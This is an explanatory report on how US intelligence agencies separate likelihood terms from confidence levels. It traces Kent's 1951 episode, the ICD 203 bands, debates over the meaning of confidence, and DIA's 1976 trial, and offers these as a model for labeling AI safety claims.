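# Intelligence estimative language and confidence levels as a model for labeling AI safety claims

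## Where the two labels come from and what they say

An AI safety claim is a statement about what an AI system can or will do, how dangerous it is, or how well a safeguard works. AI developers make these claims in system cards, which report a new model's test results, and in safety frameworks, which set out when the developer would withhold a model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute make them in test reports, and academic and nonprofit researchers make them in papers. Some claims are part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

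Readers of these documents often cannot tell how probable the author thinks a claim is, or how good the evidence for it is. Suppose one says, "This model is unlikely to help a novice make a biological weapon." The writer might mean 2 percent by "unlikely", and an official might take it to mean 30 percent. The sentence would also read the same whether the testers had spent an afternoon on trial questions or several months on controlled experiments with volunteers.

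US intelligence agencies have dealt with this problem for much longer, and they have analysts state likelihood and confidence separately. A likelihood term, such as "likely", stands for a specified range of probability. A confidence level (high, moderate or low) indicates how sound the analyst thinks the basis for the judgment is. This standard wording is called estimative language. The likelihood terms came first and grew out of a misunderstanding in 1951.

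### "Serious possibility"

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal written judgment that the agencies agree on for senior officials. NIE 29-51, issued in March 1951, assessed the danger that the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack was "a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the panel that took the draft through its main review. Thirteen years later he described what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for the CIA's in-house journal. A few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his staff had understood it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on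 the Board, who had all approved the wording, the same question. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the others spread between.

The second discovery bothered Kent more than the first. About twenty specialists had worked on the text, the Board had overseen a nearly final version, and a committee of agency heads had approved it. They had all agreed on a phrase, but nobody had asked whether they also agreed about Yugoslavia, so nobody had noticed the problem. NIE 29-51 was the twenty-ninth estimate since the office opened, and Kent wondered how many of the earlier ones had the same flaw.

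This is one man's recollection of an informal poll, and it includes only the two extremes and his own figure. Still, the spread is so wide that a more careful survey would hardly change the lesson. A government that thinks an invasion is 20 percent likely makes contingency plans, and at 80 percent it starts to act on them.

### Kent's table and its critics

Kent approached the problem by sorting the kinds of statement an intelligence report contains. In his example, an officer briefs on a photo reconnaissance flight over a country Kent calls "the Blanks". The officer first points to a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. The camera recorded it, so this is as close to fact as intelligence reporting gets. The officer then says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. The Blanks know whether it is, but the officer has to infer it from the military aircraft on the field and the look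 of the support area. Kent thought such evidence made about 90 percent of the case. Last, the officer says that the Blanks could easily lengthen the runways and that it is possible, or even probable, that they will. There is almost no evidence about whether they will, and there may be nothing to know yet, since the Blanks may not have decided.

Kent argued that most of the important statements in intelligence are inferences and forecasts like the last two, because governments guard most closely what others most want to know. Such statements need a qualifier with an agreed meaning.

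Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, set out to standardize those meanings. Their first attempt assigned odds to eleven phrases that each seemed to express a different grade of probability. They abandoned it because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have recognized them from the wording. The second attempt started from the numbers and had only five steps between certainty and impossibility. The ranges in the last column follow from Kent's margins.

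| Kent's term | Probability | Give or take about | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |

The ranges leave gaps. No term covers 12 to 20 percent, so an analyst who put an event at one chance in six had no word for it, and none covers 60 to 63 percent. Kent was also loose with the figures. In his note to readers, he glosses "unlikely", which he treats as a synonym for "probably not", as about one chance in four, while the table has 30 percent. He described the categories as rough, but they were precise enough for his purpose, which was to stop a Board member who thought 20 percent and one who thought 80 percent from signing the same phrase without realizing they disagreed.

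Kent also saw a problem with low probabilities. A 30 percent chance of something grave deserves the reader's full attention, but calling it "improbable" encourages the reader to dismiss it. His only advice was to write a few more words about such cases.

Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important matters that were neither certain nor ruled out, and on which the evidence would not support any odds. At the race track, he wrote, any of ten horses may possibly win, including the one with three legs, but there the bettor can see the legs and quote odds. Intelligence analysts often cannot. If analysts used "possible" this way, officials would know to prepare but would not take the word as an estimate of likelihood. It followed that nobody should modify the word, because a phrase like "serious possibility" hints at odds when "possible" is supposed to mean that none are available.

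Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the project. He called them the "poets", a name he admitted was mildly disparaging, and called his own side the "mathematicians". The poets held that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and that fixed definitions give language a bogus precision. They wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", which suggest odds without committing to any. Kent considered this fudging, and the poets challenged him to write something without it.

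Kent could not answer one of their arguments. There are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and a reader who ignores the table will miss the meaning however carefully the analyst chose the term. Kent conceded this and added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." The objection is empirical, and it is serious because a definition that only the writer knows doesn't help the reader.

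The mathematicians did not agree among themselves, so a reader who applied one document's definitions to another would have misread it. One research project sorted military units into "firm", "highly probable", "probable" and "possible", and its staff conceded under questioning that "firm" meant 90 to 95 percent. Photo interpreters called a function "possible" when it seemed more likely than the alternatives, and "probable" when the evidence was strong and the alternatives looked doubtful. When they had too little evidence to name a function, they used "suspect", which matched Kent's "possible".

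Kent never got his table adopted across the agencies. A few people put copies on their office walls, some wanted it printed inside the back cover of every NIE, and others laughed at it. Foster left early, and synonyms for the table's terms multiplied. Kent traced one of them, "we believe", to the Director of Central Intelligence, General Smith, and no drafter could tell a director that his phrase broke the rules. Military analysts were the most willing to adopt the table. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) quotes Kent's later recollection that the Defense Intelligence Agency, under General Daniel Graham, printed it inside the cover of its estimates.

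### The seven bands of ICD 203

The current rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2015). The Director, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, signed it in January 2015. Under the directive, analysts should indicate and explain two sources of doubt about a major judgment: how likely the event or development is, and how much confidence they have in the basis for the judgment. For likelihood, they must use one of two sets of terms.

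| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The two sets of terms express the same probabilities. The directive strongly encourages analysts to use only one set, and a document that mixes them must include a note that the terms are equivalent. Otherwise a reader might think that "probable" in one paragraph and "likely" in the next meant different probabilities.

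Unlike Kent's steps, the ICD 203 bands leave no gaps between 1 and 99 percent. They also change the probabilities attached to some of his words. Kent accepted "highly probable" as a synonym for "almost certain", at around 93 percent, whereas in ICD 203 it can go as low as 80 percent. A judgment at 60 percent was at the top of his "chances about even" range but is "likely" in ICD 203. Because the words mean different things in different schemes, a reader needs the right table to interpret them. Even with the table, a reader can't tell whether "likely" means 56 percent, which is little better than a coin toss, or 79 percent.

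ICD 203 has no equivalent of Kent's bare "possible," his term for an event whose odds the analyst cannot estimate. It also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. Kent complained that convention in his day already kept analysts from writing that something was impossible to estimate, and that officials who read such a sentence would ask what they were paying for. Under ICD 203, an analyst with very thin evidence must still choose a probability band and show in some other way how thin the evidence is.

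In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst proposes replacing the seven bands with four, on the ground that nobody can forecast human behavior finely enough to need more. The analyst also reports that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the ICD 203 framework, and that analysts frequently write "likely" and "unlikely" because, in the analyst's view, those words are more effective than specific percentages. This is one person's impression, not based on a count. If it is right, a reader who looks up "likely" in the official table may be attaching numbers that the writer never had in mind. Kent and Foster went from eleven steps to five for the same reason the analyst gives for having fewer bands. One of the four proposed bands is "possible", at 30 to 50 percent, a use of the word that Kent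 wanted to eliminate.

The bands have not changed since 2015. Of the two technical amendments since then, one concerns the office that hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicization, and the other requires agency heads to ensure annual training in the standards. In December 2025, the U.S. Congress (2025) passed a law with sections on yearly training in analytic standards and a yearly survey of analytic objectivity. The training was to include how to avoid political bias, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a report on an earlier draft. In August 2026, the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) described a bill that would write ICD 203 itself into law. The directive's position is less settled within the executive branch. It still appears in ODNI's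 *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived official list, but under a notice that the agencies' policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

### Confidence in the basis

Kent's table did not indicate the strength of the evidence. His briefing officer could say, with almost no evidence, that the Blanks would "probably" lengthen their runways, and another officer could say "probably" about something with extensive evidence. The table gave both statements 75 percent, so the reader could not tell which was better supported. Only the unmodified "possible" revealed anything about the state of the evidence, and it was used without odds.

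Kent noticed that analysts disliked a bare "it is likely that" and tended to write "we believe it is likely that", which he put down to a "compulsion towards modesty". Since "we believe" counted as a synonym for "probable", a literal reader could multiply the two probabilities and get 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, which lowers the odds from 3 to 1 to about 9 to 7. Kent was sure that writers almost never meant this, and he ruled that "likely" alone expressed the odds, whatever verb came before it. Some of those writers may have wanted to say how well supported the judgment was, which his scheme gave them no words for.

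ICD 203 treats confidence as a separate statement. According to ODNI, confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts should also name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and explain how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should identify developments that would change the level of uncertainty. The directive mentions "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level but does not define the levels.

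The best-known definitions are older. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the NIEs, set them out on a page headed "What We Mean When We Say", which it included in estimates such as the one of November 2007 on Iran's nuclear program. They run roughly as follows:

- High confidence generally means that the judgment rests on high-quality information, or that the nature of the issue makes a solid judgment possible, or both. Such a judgment is still not a fact, and it may turn out to be wrong.
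- Moderate confidence generally means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, to justify a higher level.
- Low confidence generally means that the information is of doubtful credibility or plausibility, or too fragmentary or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or that the analysts have significant concerns about the sources.

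The confidence levels are not defined by numbers. A likelihood term stands for a range that someone can later compare with events, while "moderate confidence" stands for a description of the evidence, and two careful analysts could disagree about whether that description fits. An analyst can also reach high confidence through either good information or a tractable issue, but the definitions of the two lower levels mention only information and sources. They give no guidance on how to rate a judgment that has excellent sources but concerns something hard for anyone to predict, such as what a government will do before it has decided.

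As the agencies define them, the two labels can vary independently. An analyst may have high confidence that an event has almost no chance of happening, or low confidence in a judgment that it is very likely.

### One judgment, written two ways

ICD 203 adds a rule about placement. To avoid confusion, a document must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An invented judgment about Kent's airfield breaks the rule:

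> We have moderate confidence that the Blanks are likely to lengthen the runway by the end of next year.

Some readers will take "moderate confidence" as a discount on "likely" and come away with something near even odds, much as the literal reader of "we believe it is likely" would. Others will take the two phrases as one idea expressed twice. The sentence also gives no reason for the moderate confidence, so a reader who wanted to check it would have nowhere to start. A version that follows the directive might run:

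> The Blanks are likely to lengthen the runway by the end of next year. We have moderate confidence in the basis for this judgment. Recent photographs show cleared ground at the eastern end, and one source with good access has described a construction plan. We have no second source for the plan and do not know whether the government has approved the money. Deliveries of paving equipment would make us think the extension is more likely.

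The first sentence now commits the analyst to a probability of 55 to 80 percent and a date, so anyone can check it against what happened. The second is only about the evidence, and the third gives the reader grounds to dispute it. An official who knows that the money has gone through can immediately see which part of the judgment to revise.

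## What a confidence level adds to a probability

ICD 203 contains no guidance for officials on how to use a confidence level. Suppose two judgments are both labeled "likely", one with high confidence and one with low. An official who would act the same way on both has no use for the confidence level. Whether the official should act the same way depends on the kind of decision and on what "confidence" means. Some people inside the intelligence agencies doubt that probability and confidence can vary independently.

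### Two analysts at 50 percent

An analyst who gives a probability may be unsure that it is the right one. This is called second-order uncertainty. To describe it in full, the analyst would state how credible each probability from 0 to 100 percent is as the right estimate, given the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser base their account of confidence on this idea in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018).

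Two analysts might both estimate a 50 percent chance that an army unit's new jamming device will bring down a given drone. One knows nothing about the device and considers every success rate equally likely. The other has the results of 98 tests, in which the device worked 49 times.

Statisticians often represent beliefs like these with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(1,1) is flat and stands for the analyst who knows nothing. Each success then adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*, so the analyst with the test results holds Beta(50,50). If the unit now runs ten more tests and the device works in eight, the two analysts move apart:

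| | No test results | 98 test results |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) |
| Estimate at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Belief after 8 successes in 10 | Beta(9,3) | Beta(58,52) |
| Estimate after 8 successes in 10 | 75% | about 53% |

Suppose first that there is no time for more tests. One drone is coming, and the commander must decide whether to switch the device on. If it works, it saves equipment worth $4 million. If it fails, it gives away the unit's position and costs $6 million. For a success rate *p*, the expected gain in millions is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6. The commander doesn't know *p* and has to average over its credible values, but only the mean affects the answer because the formula is linear. The mean is 0.5 for both analysts, so the commander should expect to lose $1 million by using the device and should leave it off.

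Now suppose there is time for ten tests, and the device is worth using only if its success rate is above 60 percent. For the analyst with no results, every number of successes from zero to ten is equally likely. Seven or more would raise the estimate to at least 67 percent, so there is a 4 in 11 chance that the tests will justify using the device, and testing first is worth about $700,000 on average. For the analyst with 98 results, even ten successes would raise the estimate only to about 55 percent, so the tests could not change the decision and are worth nothing. Although both analysts start with an estimate of 50 percent, the first would recommend testing and the second would advise against it.

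An immediate choice can also depend on second-order uncertainty if the same unknown success rate applies to many outcomes. If the unit must rely on the device against ten drones, both analysts expect five successes. But the analyst with no results puts the chance that the device fails all ten times at 1 in 11, while the other puts it at about 1 in 700. A commander who could survive a few failures but not ten would want to know which analyst gave the estimate.

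Many people prefer a firm probability to a vague one even for a single bet. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) explains why this is inconsistent, using a puzzle from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black marbles, and another holds an unknown mix of the two colors. People will often pay extra to bet on red from the known urn, which implies that they think red has less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown one. They will also pay extra to bet on black from the known urn, which implies the same about black. The chances of red and black can't both be below 50 percent, because every marble is one of those colors.

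### Three meanings of confidence

So far, "confidence" has meant how concentrated an analyst's beliefs are. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue that the word covers three things that can vary independently.

**Reliability of available evidence** is the extent to which a judgment rests on knowledge of the specific case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. This is the most common meaning of a confidence level in writing on intelligence. For example, a doctor might tell a patient that she almost certainly does not have a disease because the disease is rare, or because she has had a battery of tests. The first judgment may be right, but only the second rests on evidence about this patient.

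Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest measuring reliability by comparing the analyst's second-order uncertainty with what it would have been if the analyst had started with no assumptions. Suppose an analyst holds Beta(50,50) about the jamming device purely on a hunch that such gadgets work half the time. Without the hunch, that analyst would hold Beta(1,1), and the large gap shows that the narrower distribution comes entirely from the hunch. The gap is zero for the analyst with 98 test results, who started from a flat distribution, but it is also zero for an analyst who started from a flat distribution and has no evidence. Because the measure detects reliance on prior assumptions but not a lack of evidence, anyone using it would also have to report the amount of evidence.

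In standard decision theory, reliability doesn't directly affect a choice. It still matters because many people believe that a government should not harm anyone without concrete justification, however sure its officials feel. Courts exclude hearsay for a similar reason. Reliability therefore matters most for decisions that officials must defend to others, such as whether to use force.

**Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely estimates could differ and still be sensible. An analyst can quantify it by the spread of second-order uncertainty. The middle 95 percent of the distribution runs from 2.5 to 97.5 percent for the analyst with no test results, and from about 40 to 60 percent for the one with 98 results. A person with a strong hunch may see only a narrow range even though the evidence is poor, while climate scientists run rigorous simulations and still get substantially different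 answers from different models.

This meaning affects decisions that need broad agreement, such as a jury's verdict, and it can prompt an official to ask why advisers disagree. In 2011 President Obama's advisers debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95 percent, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount that when Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff trusted their methods after a run of successes, while his own work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. A single averaged figure would have hidden that the disagreement came from past experience.

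**Responsiveness to new information** is how far the estimate might move if the analysts kept working. An analyst quantifies it by giving a distribution for what the estimate will be at a future date. After ten more tests of the jamming device, the analyst who started with no results could end up between 8 and 92 percent, and the other only between 45 and 55 percent. Unlike reliability and range, responsiveness depends on the time and resources available. If nobody could arrange the tests before the drones arrived, neither estimate would be responsive, even though one analyst would still have no test results.

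In their 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with three invented reports that Obama might have received about Abbottabad. Each starts from a 70 percent chance that bin Laden is there.

| Prospects for the next month | Possible estimates at the end of the month |
|---|---|
| No new information expected | 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely |
| Small shifts expected | 0% (5% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 80% (75% chance) |
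| Decisive information possible | 0% (15% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 100% (35% chance) |

The future estimates in each row must average 70 percent, because an analyst who expects the estimate to rise should raise it now. But a president has little reason to wait in the first case and much more in the last, where there is an even chance of settling the matter within the month.

Responsiveness therefore matters in deciding when to act. When officials first told Obama about the compound in fall 2010, he asked for more intelligence. By spring 2011 they had run out of feasible ways to get it, and each week of waiting raised the risk that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this change was decisive, since neither the reliability of the evidence nor the range of opinion had shifted much. Their explanation is plausible, though the decision had many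 causes.

In their 2014 article, they held that responsiveness was the useful thing to report and that the quality of the existing evidence should have little influence on a decision. In their 2018 article, they gave all three meanings a role, and their survey experiments suggested that national security officials respond to each. The later view is better because the earlier one overlooked that officials have to justify what they do.

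In practice, a single rating mixes these meanings. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines confidence as the "soundness and stability" of the basis for a likelihood judgment. British analysts rate it based on their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A low rating might come from thin sources or a fast-moving situation, and readers can learn which only from the written statement that accompanies it. Isaksen and McNaught point out in *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence* (2019) that there is no settled method for arriving at such a rating.

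### Sylvania and Freedonia

Some intelligence professionals doubt that analysts can assign likelihood and confidence labels independently. In 2024 ODNI released a paper from the National Intelligence University, written about five years earlier, that describes likelihood and confidence as "separate but not separable". Using two fictional countries, the paper calls it plausible for analysts to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but nonsensical for them to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade tomorrow.

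The argument is that the same factors support both the confidence level and the probability. Good sources, sound logic and few gaps in the evidence make an analyst more confident, and the analyst also needs them to justify writing "almost certainly". Evidence that supports only low confidence is therefore too weak to support a probability of 95 percent.

How far this objection is right depends on what confidence means. If low confidence means a wide range of reasonable opinion, the objection is largely correct. An analyst whose overall estimate is 95 percent can give at most a one in ten chance that the right figure is 50 percent or lower, since anything more would pull the average below 95. The same limit applies if confidence means responsiveness, or how much new evidence could change the estimate. There can be at most a one in ten chance that new evidence will bring the estimate down to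 50 percent, though with a war at stake, even that might justify another day of collection. An estimate near 50 percent has far more room to be wrong or to move. Readers can therefore already infer a good deal about these two kinds of confidence from the likelihood term when it is near either end of the scale.

The objection fails if low confidence means unreliable evidence. An analyst could sensibly reverse the paper's example and write, "Sylvania almost certainly will not invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in the basis for this judgment, because we have no sources in Sylvania." Countries rarely invade each other on any given day, so the analyst can be nearly certain with no evidence about Sylvania, just as the doctor could be about the rare disease. The paper's version sounds absurd because an invasion tomorrow is so improbable to begin with that only strong, specific evidence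 could make it almost certain.

Confidence can also change while the judgment stays the same. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA from 2006 to 2009, describes an example in *The intelligence system got it right on Syria*, a 2011 op-ed carried by the Bangor Daily News. In the summer of 2007, US analysts were preparing to reaffirm that Iran was "determined" to acquire a nuclear weapon, but to lower their confidence from high to medium. They had found nothing to contradict the judgment, but their information was getting old. New intelligence superseded the draft before it was published.

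### The reactor at al-Kibar

That same summer, Hayden gave President George W. Bush a judgment close to the pairing in the Sylvania example. In the spring, US agencies had obtained photographs from inside a building near al-Kibar, in the eastern Syrian desert, that showed a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Hayden told Bush he had high confidence that it was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for ten years. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built the reactor, and low confidence that it was part of a nuclear weapons program.

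Hayden believed the last point despite his low confidence rating. In the op-ed, he writes that he told the president the reactor *was* part of a weapons program. The Syrians would hardly have taken such a risk for anything less, and the CIA could think of no other use for the building. He gave the judgment low confidence because nobody had found the other essential parts of a program, such as a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, or work on a warhead. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who took part in the deliberations as officials, also recall in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011) that Hayden made his belief clear. They were defending Vice President Cheney's call for a US strike, which gave them a reason to play down any doubts, but their account matches Hayden's on this point.

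In April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed the Syrian reactor site, U.S. officials explained the low-confidence label to reporters. In the transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), one official said of the reactor's weapons purpose: "We believe it, but it's low based on the physical evidence." After repeated questions, including whether the United States had told the Israelis about its low confidence, another official said the labels separated conclusions backed by a large body of evidence from those without one, and did not mean "more or less sure". That explanation almost exactly matches Friedman and Zeckhauser's definition of reliability of evidence.

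*Correcting the Rewritten Record*, in the Washington Examiner, rejected this explanation. It imagined a neighbor whose garage contains a chassis, an engine block, a gas tank and a transmission, but no seats, spark plugs or fan belt. Nobody, it argued, would have low confidence that he was building a car, because the missing parts could be somewhere else or not yet bought. The analogy works against anyone who takes "low confidence" to mean "probably not", but less well against Hayden, who agreed that the evidence pointed to a weapons program. It does raise the question, which his label left open, of whether the CIA would have expected to find a reprocessing plant if Syria had one. If so, failing to find one should have lowered the probability of a weapons program; otherwise it was little evidence either way.

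The label seems to have affected the decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote Hayden's memoir, in which he recalls Bush observing that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat. Low confidence in a weapons program made a strike very hard to justify, and Bush ruled it out. Bush's memoirs also mention the doubts Hayden expressed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cheney's Facts*. Other considerations also weighed against a strike. Abrams and colleagues say that the advisers had few doubts about the reactor's purpose and that their real disagreement was about what to do. Some worried about a wider war, and some favored diplomacy.

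Friedman and Zeckhauser add that waiting carried little risk, because analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material and there were still ways to learn more. The transcript of the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* suggests there was less time. Officials believed that by August 2007 the reactor could have started up at any time. Syria would still have needed to run it and then extract the plutonium in a plant that nobody had located.

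Does al-Kibar show that near-certainty and low confidence can attach to the same proposition? Formally it does, since officials said that they believed the weapons judgment and gave it low confidence in the same breath. But "part of a nuclear weapons program" runs together two claims. One is about purpose: Syria built the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. The other is about the rest of the program: Syria had, or was building, the means to turn that plutonium into a bomb. The strong belief mostly concerned the purpose, which the analysts inferred by ruling out alternatives. The missing evidence mostly concerned the rest of the program. An invented version that separates them might run:

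> Syria almost certainly built the reactor to produce plutonium for weapons. We have moderate confidence in the basis for this judgment. The reactor has no power lines and is poorly suited to research, but we have no direct evidence of Syria's intentions. Syria is likely to be preparing a way to extract the plutonium. We have low confidence in the basis for this judgment, because we have found no reprocessing plant and are inferring one from the reactor.

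Most of the strangeness disappears. Bush would also have seen that the weakly supported claim was the one that bore on whether the threat was imminent. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the briefing, made only the narrower claim that there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, and that claim needed no warning about confidence.

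Al-Kibar is therefore a weaker counterexample to the National Intelligence University paper than it first appears. It still shows that a low confidence level can add information to a high probability, because even the judgment about the site's purpose was reached by ruling out other explanations, without direct evidence. It also shows that a surprising pair of labels may mean that one sentence contains two claims.

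### Ranges and plain accounts

The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released sets out four options for the agencies: reinforce confidence levels with clearer guidance, refine the concept, replace it, or do nothing. Clearer guidance would help only if the concept were sound, and the paper suggests that it isn't. The paper also notes that most products seem to default to "moderate". Because the label rarely varies, readers learn very little from it.

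An analyst could instead give a range of probabilities, writing "between 40 and 80 percent" rather than "60 percent, low confidence". The range would be narrower when the evidence was better. This would put both kinds of uncertainty on a single numerical scale.

Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that, for an immediate choice, a range is only a roundabout way of giving a single number. They imagine two urns that look the same, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent. Anyone who picks an urn blindly and draws a marble has a 60 percent chance of red. With two 80 percent urns and one 40 percent urn, the chance would be 67 percent. A range likewise implies a single number, which depends on how much weight each part of the range deserves. Analysts are better placed than officials to choose those weights.

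They think the Abbottabad debate shows what happens otherwise. Obama heard estimates ranging from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent, complained of "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on roughly even odds. A simple average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is about 69 percent. The lowest estimate came from a team told to be skeptical, so if anything it deserved less weight. The figures come from secondhand accounts of the meetings, and Obama may have had his own reasons for caution, but he clearly had to combine the estimates himself when his analysts could have done it.

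Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that a range can still be informative. "Between 0 and 100 percent" and "50 percent" can differ for someone who has the option of waiting, as they did for the two analysts with the jamming device. But they object that readers can't tell from a range what kind of uncertainty it represents. "40 to 80 percent" could mean that the analysts disagree, that the evidence is thin, or that the estimate may move next month. They recommend giving one probability and stating separately how far it might shift within a set period.

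The other replacement is to drop the rating and describe the evidence. At al-Kibar, this would have meant telling Bush that the reactor had no plausible civilian use and that nobody had found a reprocessing plant. He would have lost nothing by not hearing "low confidence", and reporters in 2008 would have been less confused. But descriptions are hard to compare. An official with thirty judgments to read can pick out the ones marked "low" much faster than he can read thirty paragraphs about sources. The UK government has its analysts provide both a rating and a statement of what causes the remaining uncertainty, what effect it has and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. The statement, unlike the rating, can help an official decide whether to act, wait or ask for better evidence.

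## Agency records of attempts to standardize the labels

US agencies were trying to get analysts to use standard labels decades before ICD 203. The best-documented early attempt is a 1976 trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), where analysts put a percentage on a judgment and a letter on its sources. This was an early form of what this report calls a paired label, which states likelihood and confidence separately for the same claim. Marchio reconstructs the trial from declassified memos and interviews in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026). He evaluated analysis at ODNI for years and led the 2014 rewrite of ICD 203, so he is partly describing his own side of the argument.

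### The 1976 trial

The pressure to standardize came from readers of intelligence reports. In June 1973 Andrew Marshall, who worked for Henry Kissinger at the White House, told agency heads that their methods of communicating uncertainty were unsatisfactory. An official on the staff that reviewed intelligence products replied that the agencies had been discussing the matter for more than ten years, with unimpressive results.

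The Pentagon pushed hardest. In May 1975, Anthony Cordesman, who evaluated intelligence products for the Secretary of Defense's office, complained that far too many of them buried the limits of their evidence in footnotes, failed to separate conclusions based on intelligence from views that were merely reasonable, and did not quantify their uncertainty. In October he added that readers often had "no way of knowing the reliability of the data they are given." He was asking for both the odds and the quality of the evidence.

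In spring 1974, DIA's director had already proposed an interagency group on uncertainty that DIA would chair. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, doubted that anyone could completely solve the problem and did not want a new body for it. He encouraged DIA to continue in the areas it knew, so whatever it developed would bind only DIA.

General Daniel Graham, who had worked under Kent, then took over DIA. In a September 1975 memorandum, DIA printed a version of Kent's table that closed the gaps between the original's ranges, so that "probable" covered 60 to 90 percent and "improbable" 10 to 40 percent.

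The trial began in January 1976, just after Graham left. Analysts added percentages and letters to selected Defense Intelligence Notices, which covered current events, and to some longer appraisals and estimates. The percentage gave the probability that a judgment was valid, and the letter gave the analyst's confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium and C for low). In an invented example, an analyst predicts that a regiment will move to the border by June and marks the judgment "70 percent" and "B".

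At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers of the notices how useful they had found the additions, and 128 replied. A majority favored the percentages. They said the numbers increased their confidence in the information and in DIA's judgment, and made briefings based on DIA material more credible. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. As a group, they thought statements of uncertainty were most useful in reports on current events, somewhat less useful in estimates, and least useful in basic reference material.

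The survey is weak evidence for the percentages. Only 17 percent of the readers replied, and a majority of those 128 could be as few as 65 people, or 9 percent of those asked. Readers with strong views either way were probably more likely to answer. The survey also measured whether readers liked the percentages. If the percentages made readers trust the notices more, that was an improvement only if the notices deserved more trust, which the survey could not establish.

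In July 1976 DIA dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all major judgments and projections in the notices. It also decided to try similar procedures in some estimates and in some of its reports on the makeup of foreign forces. Marchio reports that the letters got a lukewarm response but gives no reason. Readers may have assumed that the percentage already accounted for the quality of the sources. Some DIA products of the period noted that their numerical judgments took confidence in the evidence into account. Without the letters, though, readers could no longer tell from a notice whether a 50 percent judgment was based on 98 tests or on no evidence.

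### Why the percentages faded

For a while the practice seemed likely to last. DIA arranged courses on assessing and expressing uncertainty, and by early 1979 a statistics course for analysts and managers had 210 graduates, including 134 from DIA and 44 from the CIA. In May 1978 the White House budget office reported that one Pentagon office had singled out DIA's "quantitative confidence statements" for praise. DIA's head of production thought that using even simple numbers made analysts consider alternatives and how likely each was.

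By then its sponsors had left. The White House committee through which readers had pressed for change ceased to exist in 1976. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense whose complaints had prompted the trial, left in January 1977. General Samuel Wilson, who became DIA's director in May 1976, thought analysts should be able to use numbers if weather forecasters could. He retired in August 1977. His successor, General Eugene Tighe, had commented in 1975 on a planned paper about stating uncertainty explicitly, and doubted that "it could be done or would be useful."

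The percentages continued at least until August 1977, the month Wilson retired, and probably survived in some form for two more years. Marchio counts the departures among the most important reasons the percentages disappeared, but he has found no document that settles the question. His explanation fits the timing and the way the trial was set up, since no rule required other agencies to use percentages and the practice at DIA depended on a director who wanted it. A CIA graduate of the statistics course found no support in his office for applying any of it to political analysis.

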